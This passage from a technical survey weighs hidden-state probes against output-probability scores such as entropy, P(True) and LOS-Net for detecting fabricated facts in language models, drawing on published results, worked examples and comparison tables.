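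Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured the information lost at each stage, though for images rather than fabricated text. They showed vision-language models a scene and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was in it. They trained linear probes to predict other facts about the scene from the hidden states and logits that produced that word. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The first two columns show accuracy averaged over classes, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects (lower is better).

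| Input to the probe | Object's colour | Object's size | Error in count of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 500 to 600 highest logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| The same logits with only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Guessing | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

For the object in the question, a probe on several hundred logits did almost as well as one on the best hidden state. Keeping only the top 20 logits removed about half of the probe's advantage over guessing on colour. For objects the question did not mention, even the larger set of logits lacked much of the information. A fabricated name is more like the object in the question, because the model is writing about it at the time. But nobody has run this experiment on fabrications, so the losses may differ in size.

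### What the last layers change

The vector h in the equation above is the hidden state after a normalisation step, which divides the state by a measure of its size before the unembedding. The state's overall length therefore doesn't directly affect the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models use this step to adjust their confidence.

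In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps a 768-dimensional hidden state to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits. Certain neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely to those directions. This increases the hidden state's norm, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks the part of the state that affects the logits. The logits move closer together but stay in the same order.

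Suppose three tokens have logits of 5, 3 and 2, and the useful part of the hidden state has length 3. An entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, which scales the logits by 3/5, to 3, 1.8 and 1.2. The top token's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.68 and the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.83, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens, both with the normalisation free to respond and with it held constant. Holding the normalisation constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in other model families, including in LLaMA2 7B.

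The logits only nearly determine the final state because these dozen directions affect them so weakly that ordinary rounding can erase the effect. The neurons also make entropy harder to interpret, because it reflects a general confidence setting as well as the available alternatives. In repeated passages, for example, entropy neurons raise the entropy, which Stolfo and colleagues interpret as a hedge against confident mistakes. They also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A correct but rare surname might have a low probability partly because of these neurons. A probe could in principle correct for both adjustments, but the study did not test this on fabrications.

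Most probes read a layer before the last. The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues, for example, reads layer 30 of 32 in the smaller Llama model. The two layers after it can overwrite part of that state, and their attention blocks can bring in information from earlier tokens. The logits can therefore lack information that is easy to find at layer 30, or contain information that layer 30 lacks. Only the final hidden state, from which the model computes the logits, is guaranteed to hold at least as much information as they do.

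### Before and after the token

In the usual comparison, even a last-layer probe reads the hidden state one position after the state that produced the token's score.

Suppose a model invents a citation to "Sarah Lindqvist" and gives the surname, a single token in this example, a probability of 0.03 after "Sarah". The probability might be just as low if Lindqvist were the paper's real author, because many surnames could follow "Sarah". Once the decoder picks the surname, the model processes it together with "Sarah" and the paper's topic, and the new hidden state can reflect whether this combination matches anything from training.

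In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the hidden states that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing the activations along these directions affected whether a chat model refused to answer, so the model uses the signal. But a model can recognise an entity and still make a false claim about it, so a test for recognition would not flag a famous scientist's name on a paper they never wrote.

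How much extra information the probe has depends on the length of the entity. In "14 March 1962", the model computes the probability of "62" after it has processed "14 March 19". The last token is therefore the only part of the entity that the model has not processed when it computes the token scores. For a one-token name, that is the entire name. For a long journal reference, it may be a closing page number, and most of the mistakes could already have affected earlier token scores.

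Another experiment by Obeso and colleagues suggests that processing the finished text matters a great deal. They trained LoRA probes on five models and tested each probe on answers written by the other four. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. A model that did not write an answer has no record of the writing model's uncertainty, so the signal must come from processing the text, or from the low probability that the model itself assigns to it.

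Researchers could remove the difference in timing by moving the probe back one token, so that it reads the state that produced the token probability. Alternatively, they could add the distribution at the next position to the output signals, since the model computes it from the same position that the probe reads. The entropy and perplexity scores in the Llama comparison leave out this distribution, so some of the probe's lead may come from timing rather than from access to hidden states. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole answers, running the probe before the answer exists in one setting and afterwards in another.

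### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that takes account of the work a detector has to do. It starts from a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Let Y be the label and X the input. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty any predictor in V can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

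Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label. (The formal definition uses an infimum, in case no predictor reaches the minimum exactly.) Usable information is the reduction in this penalty compared with having no input, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If half of all entities are fabricated, the best prediction without any input is a probability of 0.5 for every entity, which gives an average penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the best linear probe lowers the average penalty to 0.45, the hidden states hold 0.24 nats of usable information for linear probes. The penalty is the cross-entropy that probes minimise in training, so measuring usable information requires only a trained probe and held-out examples.

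When V includes every possible function, this becomes Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains the same Shannon information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. A language model's layers do something comparable to decryption when they turn tokens into a state from which a linear probe can pick out fabricated names.

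The same effect can favour entropy over a hidden state. Suppose only two tokens compete, and let z be the difference between their logits. Wrong answers have z = 0, while correct ones have z = 4 or z = −4 equally often. A linear probe on z has an AUC of 0.5, because the errors lie in the middle and a linear score can only rise or fall as z increases. Entropy is 0.69 for the errors and 0.09 for the correct answers, so its AUC is 1, even though it is a function of z and contains less information. A linear probe is therefore not guaranteed to match entropy, and entropy can beat it on TriviaQA with the 8B model even if the hidden state contains more information.

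### From conditional probing to conditional gain

Usable information describes one input at a time, so it does not show what hidden states contribute once a detector already has the output signals. The most common comparison subtracts one standalone result from another:

Perf(H) − Perf(B)

The Llama comparison computes Perf(H) − Perf(B), where H is the hidden state, B is the baseline input, and Perf is any measure of performance. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this difference can mislead, using the example of parts of speech, which a word's identity usually determines. A representation that covered only the ambiguous words would score worse than word identity, so the difference would be negative even though the representation supplied exactly the information that word identity lacks.

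Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together:

Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0])

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and the zeros stand in for the missing hidden state. When Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

The choice of comparison can change a study's conclusions. In the language model ELMo, the standalone comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. When Hewitt and colleagues included word identity in both probes, they measured 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was in information that word identity already supplied.

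Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, apply the same idea to AUC. Their conditional gain is

Δ = AUC(S + H) − AUC(S)

S is a detector trained on the output signals together, and S + H is the same detector with the score of a hidden-state probe as an added input. Both use the same labelled examples and the same test items. Training S on labels too prevents a benefit of labelled training from being mistaken for a benefit of hidden states.

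An ideal combined detector could always ignore the output signals, so the conditional gain should be at least as large as the probe's lead over S. On LongFact with the 70B Llama model, the linear probe led entropy by 0.155, so hidden states clearly add something to that entropy score. But this lead doesn't show what they would add to a detector trained on several token scores, the entity's length and the text itself. For example, a probe may have learned that exact dates are false more often than countries, and a text classifier could learn the same rule.

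### Two invented probes

Suppose a test set contains 100 fabricated and 100 supported entities. Entropy is high for 80 of the fabricated entities and 20 of the supported. With ties counted as half, the AUC for entropy is 0.80.

Probe A gives a high score exactly when entropy is high. Its AUC is also 0.80, which is respectable on its own, but its conditional gain is zero because the probe is only another way to compute the entropy.

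Probe B never fires when entropy is high. Among the low-entropy entities, it fires on 18 of the 20 fabricated ones and 2 of the 80 supported ones. On its own it misses 82 of the 100 fabricated entities, and its AUC is only 0.58. Combined with entropy, it divides the test set into three groups:

| Group | Fabricated | Supported | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, probe B fires | 18 | 2 | 90% |
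| High entropy | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Low entropy, probe B does not fire | 2 | 78 | 2.5% |

A combined detector ranks the groups in this order. It correctly orders the equivalent of 8,900 of the 10,000 possible pairs of a fabricated and a supported entity, for an AUC of 0.89 and a conditional gain of 0.09. In a standalone comparison, probe B would have scored 0.22 below entropy and well below probe A, even though probe B finds nearly all the confident errors and probe A finds none.

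Real probes probably do some of both. Hidden states may hold new information even when the conditional gain is zero, because a linear probe may be unable to extract it or there may be too few examples to learn from. The result depends on the probe type, the layer and the output signals in S.

### Why a high baseline can hide a gain

The conditional gain cannot exceed 1 − AUC(S). If the output signals reach an AUC of 0.99, a perfect probe can add only 0.01. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 fixes half of the pairs that the baseline ordered wrongly, while the larger gain from 0.70 to 0.75 fixes a sixth.

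For Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues report a gain of 0.0016 over a baseline of 0.989 when the model had to recall security-catalogue identifiers, and a gain of 0.029 over a baseline of 0.820 on multiple-choice questions. The second gain is 18 times the first, but the two are similar as shares of the pairs that the baseline ordered wrongly, at roughly 14% and 16%. The 14% figure is imprecise because the confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.0006 to 0.0028.

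Dividing the gain in AUC by the difference between 1 and the baseline assumes that a detector could reach 1, which label errors can make impossible. Against Claude's labels, even a perfect detector might reach only about 0.89, so the largest possible gain over an output baseline of 0.80 would be 0.09 rather than 0.20. Label errors can also inflate the gain, because a probe that has learned which true claims Claude tends to label as fabricated will raise the AUC without detecting more fabrications.

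## The view that models hold knowledge their output probabilities do not show

If probes outperform token scores because of what hidden states contain, token scores should measure factual uncertainty poorly, and probes should be able to identify true answers from hidden states even when the model gives false answers a higher probability. Evidence supports both predictions, and some researchers describe the difference between hidden states and output probabilities as knowledge that a model holds but does not express. The evidence is strongest for short questions with one right answer, and the size of the difference depends heavily on which output score the researchers chose for comparison.

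### Why token scores misstate doubt about facts

A next-token distribution reflects uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about facts. Suppose a model is asked who discovered radium and splits its probability between "Marie" (0.35), "Madame" (0.33) and "Curie" (0.30), with 0.02 left for other people. The entropy is about 1.17 nats. On another question, it splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 between two different people, and the entropy is 0.61 nats. Entropy and token probability both rank the radium answer as more suspect, although the model puts 98% of its probability on one person there and only 70% on the other question.

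In long answers, the choice of which fact to mention adds more entropy of this kind, usually at the start of a name, where span-max will pick it up. By contrast, the later tokens of an invented name can have high probability, because the model computes each token's probability given the tokens already written, true or false. This is probably why Snel and Oh found so little signal after the first token of an unsupported passage.

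Adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning solves the wording problem, at least for short answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on trivia and mathematics. For base models, which have been trained only to predict the next token, this confidence nearly always matched accuracy when the model answered directly.

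They explain this by the training loss. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, moving some probability away from its most likely answer would lower the loss, and a long training run should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make that adjustment only if it can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first token. Confidence did not match accuracy on mathematics problems when the models reasoned step by step. For simple factual questions, therefore, a base model's output contains a good measure of its uncertainty, but no single token score captures it.

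### What post-training changes

Training after the base stage can distort a model's output probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and one further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated.

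*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further supervised training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.034, while more reinforcement learning or DPO did not fix the underlying problem. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning, also a form of supervised training, made open models overconfident on MMLU regardless of the instruction data used. The supervised training in *Know When You're Wrong* covered the same tasks as its tests, which may be why it helped.

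Overconfidence doesn't necessarily make a score worse at detecting errors. If training raised every confidence of 0.6 to 0.9 and every 0.8 to 0.97, calibration would suffer, but the order of the answers, and so the AUC, would stay the same. A better test is to compare AUCs before and after post-training. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) provides results that allow this comparison. The table compares the lowest token probability within the answer with a linear probe on the answer's last token. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and the film questions ask who played a given role.

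| Questions | Model | Base: token probability | Base: probe | Instruction-tuned: token probability | Instruction-tuned: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Films | Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
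| Films | Llama-3-8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The probe's lead over the token score is larger for the instruction-tuned model in all six rows, and on TriviaQA the probe has no lead for the base models. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the lead grows almost entirely because the token score drops by 0.11. On the film questions, the token score barely changes and the probe improves instead. Post-training therefore seems to damage token scores in some cases, but this only partly explains why probes do better on chat models. The comparison is rough because the base and instruction-tuned versions had different prompts and made different mistakes.

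### Semantic entropy probes

In an earlier paper, *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for factual doubt in hidden states without using correctness labels. They sampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy, and divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. They then trained a linear probe to predict the group from one hidden state of a single answer. The method worked even with the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

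On new tasks, these probes detected errors better than probes trained directly on correctness, although sampling ten answers worked better still. Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so hidden states should encode it more directly than they encode truth, which depends on the outside world.

Semantic entropy probes show that a single hidden state can encode uncertainty about meaning separately from uncertainty about wording. They are weaker evidence for hidden knowledge, because their training target comes from the model's own sampled answers. A perfect probe would only match semantic entropy, so it would also miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

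### Reading the exact answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues returned to correctness labels but changed which token's hidden state the probe uses. Earlier probes usually used the last token of the question or of the response. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the end of the sentence has little to do with whether the answer is right. They therefore used a language model to find the exact answer, here "Hartford", and trained the probe on the hidden state of the answer's last token.

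The experiments covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, the probe's AUC was 0.71 on the last token of the response, 0.76 on the last token of the question and 0.85 on the exact answer. On mathematics problems, moving the probe from the end of the response to the exact answer raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.92. For the tuned Llama model, the same change raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.95 on mathematics but by only 0.02 on TriviaQA.

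Token scores also improve when they cover only the answer. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, the score based on the lowest logit rose from 0.63 over the whole response to 0.75 over the exact answer. Comparing a probe applied to the best token with a token score averaged over the whole response will therefore exaggerate the benefit of hidden states. When both used only the exact answer, the probe still scored 0.10 higher for Mistral and 0.04 higher for Llama.

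The probe's lead was much larger on Winobias, where the model must decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to. The probe scored 0.92 for the tuned Mistral model, compared with 0.53 for the lowest-logit score. But models tend to fail when the right answer goes against a gender stereotype, so a probe could learn to flag answers that match the stereotype. A classifier that reads only the text might learn the same rule.

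The logit baseline also seems weaker than it needed to be. The paper describes its logit scores as log-probabilities, but the lowest log-probability and the lowest probability rank answers identically, so their AUCs should be equal. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, the AUC is 0.80 with the logit score and 0.85 with the probability. The logit scores are more likely raw logits, which are not on a common scale until the softmax normalizes them. The main results include only the logit scores, and the probabilities are in the appendix.

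The most direct evidence that models hold knowledge their output probabilities do not show comes from using the probe to choose between answers. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe pick the one most likely to be right. This raised accuracy on all three datasets they tried. On TriviaQA, the gains reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one. A majority vote would fail on those questions, so the probe must be using something other than how often an answer appears.

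### The cross-dataset test

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each of the ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. In these tests, the probes rarely had a higher AUC than the lowest-logit score, which needs no training. Most of the probes' AUCs were above 0.5, which, without that comparison, seemed to support earlier claims that models encode truth in one general way.

Even this comparison favours the probes, because the researchers replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so 0.3 counted as 0.7. They did this because a reversed signal is still informative, but someone using the probe on new questions would have to label some of them first to know whether to reverse it.

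The researchers' explanation is that models encode several kinds of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. Probes did transfer between TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film questions, which all require recalling facts, and between some tests of common sense. That is encouraging for detecting fabricated names, dates and citations, because getting these right also depends on recall. But format matters too, since Obeso and colleagues' trivia-trained probes performed poorly on long answers.

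### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

"Knowledge" had no agreed measure in this work until Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed one. A scoring method S assigns a number to each possible answer to a question q. The model's knowledge, relative to that method, is the share of pairs in which a correct answer a scores higher than a wrong answer b:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

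The pairs combine every correct phrasing with every plausible wrong answer. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if all the pairs are in the right order and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal computations gives a higher average K than every score based on its token probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These facts are hard to guess, and each question usually has a single answer. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, plus the model's top choice, and had a larger language model grade them. If the reference answer was missing, they added it by hand.

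The researchers used three external scores and one internal score. The first external score, P(a | q), is the probability that the model produces the answer given the question, calculated as the product of the answer's token probabilities. The second is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so that long answers are not penalised for their length. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model marks a proposed answer as correct when shown it with the question. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it has read the question and answer.

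Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores for two correct and four wrong answers, which form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Correct? | P(a \| q) | Normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
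| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Only the probe ranks both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones. P(a | q) ranks "Volvo Buses" last and "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", so it orders three pairs correctly. Normalising the probabilities moves "BMW Group" above "Volvo", which leaves two correct pairs. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which does not count as a correct pair.

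The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a relative gap of 40%.

The definition puts P(a | q) at a disadvantage because it compares each correct phrasing with each wrong answer. A rare phrasing of the right answer can have a lower probability than a wrong answer, even when the model gives the right company far more probability overall. None of the three external scores adds up the probabilities of different phrasings. Doing so might have narrowed the average gap, though it would not have helped in the Volvo example, where BMW has nearly all the probability.

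A probe can also have a high K and still fail to detect fabrications. In the example, the probe ranks the answers correctly but scores them all below 0.5, so a detector with that threshold would reject both correct answers. K compares answers to one question, whereas a detector needs one threshold that works across many claims. Gekhman and colleagues note that a scoring method can perform quite differently on the two tasks.

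### Right answers that 1,000 samples missed

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to these samples by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. If this result holds up, it is the strongest evidence that models store facts they almost never output.

Another possible explanation is that the probe partly responds to how well-formed a name is. Its correct training examples were the model's top choices, and its wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces much odder text. The reference answers are all names from a database, while some of the 1,000 samples may be garbled or invented. A useful control would be to include among the candidates the reference answer from a different question of the same type. If the probe ranked that wrong but well-formed name first, the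 9% would be an overestimate.

The practical benefit was small. Using the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's top choice and 22.3% for the sample with the highest P(a | q). Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the candidates included the reference answer. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained only one percentage point over its top choice, while Llama, with the smallest gap, gained 3.3. A large gap in K evidently does not lead to better answers, perhaps because K counts every pair, while accuracy depends only on the highest-ranked answer.

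### The trained probe and its untrained rivals

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, while the external scores had no training. This difference could give the probe an advantage, and Gekhman and colleagues address part of this concern. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test set and, for the marriage questions, made sure that no one asked about in one set was the answer in the other. Training on half as many questions gave almost the same result. They also trained only on questions the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than which questions are hard.

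These steps make it unlikely that the probe learned the test answers during training. But it may still have learned from the labels what a correct answer looks like, and the comparison doesn't include an output-based detector trained on the same labels. The researchers say they set out only to show that hidden knowledge exists, for which one successful internal score is enough.

The paper's definition requires one internal score to beat every possible external score, but its experiments tested only three external scores. A classifier trained on all the logits would also count as an external score, and it could reproduce almost any linear probe on the final hidden state. The results therefore show only that the probe beats three common ways of using token probabilities.

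### Asking the model whether an answer is true

P(True) was the best of the three external scores for every model and type of question, which is why Llama's gap is only 14%. A model can therefore assign a correct answer a low probability when generating it but a high one when judging it. This supports the idea that models hold knowledge that their output does not normally show, but it also means some of that knowledge is available without hidden states. P(True) requires a separate prompt for each claim, so it is not a single-pass score.

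Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, take this objection furthest. They gave models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, yet a linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964.

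Most of that signal was already in the output. The logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO" had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The difference was lower for invalid conclusions but always above zero, so the model never answered "NO". Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The base version of the model showed a similar bias toward "YES", so later training did not create it. In the 8B model, the logit difference had an AUC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier papers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits, and they cite both Orgad and Gekhman.

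The misplaced threshold can't explain why probes have higher AUCs than token scores, because AUC doesn't change when every item's score shifts by the same amount, so the relevant comparison is between their AUCs. The difference at 8B is small partly because the logit difference put only 2% of pairs in the wrong order, which left little room for improvement. The probe's AUC was 0.008 higher, equal to about 40% of the misordered pairs.

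The logic task also differs from recalling a name because its premises contain all the information required. The other task, which asks where an ant ends up after a series of moves, may be more informative because the 0.6B model could only partly solve it. On short paths, the probe had an AUC of 0.704 and the logit difference 0.587, a much larger lead for the probe than on the logic task. Fabricating names may be more like the ant task, because models are more likely to invent details about subjects they have only partly learned.

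The wording of the question can make P(True) look worse than it should. When Villuri and colleagues had models answer with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03 for one ordering of the options, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. Gekhman and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues used the letters A and B for P(True), but with A for a correct answer, which is probably easier for a model to follow. The stated source of the answer also matters, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The best P(True) prompt might therefore narrow the gap further.

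### Known-entity features as a possible mechanism

Ferrando and colleagues found entity-recognition directions, which offer one explanation of how a model could hold information that its token probabilities do not show. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, then looked for features that were active almost exclusively for one of the two groups.

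The features that worked best across basketball players, films, cities and songs were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make it answer instead. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but the altered model invented an answer.

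When the model recalls facts about an entity, certain attention heads normally copy them from the entity's name to the position where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also reduced these heads' attention to the name. When the heads copy nothing useful from the name, the later layers still produce a distribution over next tokens, which may concentrate on a common surname or a plausible year. The entropy could then be low even though a middle layer had represented the entity as unfamiliar.

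That last step is a hypothesis, because the experiments link the features to refusals and to attention but do not compare them with token scores on the same fabricated answers. The features also concern the entity in the question, whereas a fabricated entity is usually in the answer. To test the mechanism on long answers, researchers could measure the unknown-entity feature on each name a model writes and check whether it still predicts fabrication among names with equally low entropy.

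## The view that training and weak baselines explain the advantage

Gekhman and colleagues compared a trained probe with untrained scores. Most comparisons between probes and token scores share this imbalance, so probes may do better simply because they learn from labels and are compared with token scores that are easy to beat. A few detectors now learn from token probabilities, much as probes learn from hidden states. On short factual questions, these detectors close roughly half of the gap between untrained token scores and probes.

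### Unequal supervision

A probe learns from thousands of labels which mistakes a model tends to make, whereas entropy is calculated without labels, using the same formula for a biography and a medical answer.

Labels would also help a detector that had no access to hidden states. With enough labeled examples, a classifier can learn which tokens in an answer matter, or how much weight to give a single spike in uncertainty compared with a high average across the answer.

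The lead of a trained probe over raw entropy therefore combines an effect of labels with an effect of hidden states. To separate them, researchers need a third detector, a classifier that uses only token probabilities and learns from the same labels as the probe. The lead then splits into two parts:

AUC(probe) − AUC(entropy) = T + R

T = AUC(trained output detector) − AUC(entropy)

R = AUC(probe) − AUC(trained output detector)

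T measures the benefit of labels and better output features. R is the probe's remaining lead over an output detector with the same training. If entropy scored 0.71, the trained output detector 0.82 and the probe 0.87, T would be 0.11 and R 0.05, so labels and better output features would explain about two thirds of the probe's lead over entropy. If the sceptical view is right, T should be large and R small. Unlike the conditional gain, R compares two separate detectors, so it can be zero even if each catches errors the other misses.

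### LOS-Net

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues introduced LOS-Net, a trained output detector, in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (2025). For each token of an answer, LOS-Net takes the model's next-token distribution, sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest and keeps the top 1,000. Sorting lets the same network work with models that have different vocabularies, but it removes the words, so LOS-Net can't distinguish a split between "March" and "May" from the same split between "March" and "14".

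LOS-Net also receives the probability of the chosen token and its rank, which is the number of vocabulary tokens with a higher probability:

rᵢ = number of tokens v with P(v) > P(tᵢ)

The rank separates cases that the probability alone does not. A token with probability 0.1 may be the model's top choice in a very flat distribution, or a distant second to a token with probability 0.9. The network combines the two numbers as

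RE = p · r′ · w₁ + p · w₂

where p is the chosen token's probability, r′ is its rank rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and w₁ and w₂ are vectors learned in training. A linear layer compresses the 1,000 sorted probabilities, and the result joins RE to form one vector per answer token. A transformer with one or two layers and about a million parameters then reads the sequence of vectors and produces a single score for the answer.

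Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, LOS-Net can come arbitrarily close to the mean, minimum or maximum of the token probabilities. In principle, it should therefore do at least as well as those untrained scores, but the proof does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

For error detection, they used three datasets from Orgad and colleagues: HotpotQA, the questions about film roles, and IMDB, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each had 10,000 training answers, labelled by comparison with a reference answer. They also trained two smaller detectors on only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks, without the rest of the distribution.

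The 2025 preprint of *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues; final version March 2026) does not include a hidden-state detector, and it lists the missing information from hidden states as a limitation. Probe results for the same models and datasets come from another paper by the same lead authors, *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025). They fitted a logistic regression to every layer at six token positions, the first three and last three of the response, and kept the combination of layer and position that did best on validation data.

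The table combines the two sets of results. "Best untrained" is the highest of the untrained output scores, and "chosen tokens only" is the better of the two smaller detectors.

| Dataset | Model | Best untrained | Chosen tokens only | LOS-Net | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Mistral-7B | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 0.799 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.797 |
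| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.675 | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.806 |
| Films | Mistral-7B | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.722 | 0.749 |
| Films | Llama-3-8B | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.774 | 0.836 |
| Films | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.742 | 0.781 | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | Mistral-7B | 0.620 | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.976 |
| IMDB | Llama-3-8B | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.936 |
| IMDB | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.748 | 0.877 | 0.882 | 0.938 |

In every row, LOS-Net beats the best untrained score, and the probe beats LOS-Net by 0.03 to 0.07. The gains from training are by far the largest on IMDB, but they are weak evidence about fabrication. The model chooses between two labels there, so a detector could do well just by learning that one of them is wrong more often.

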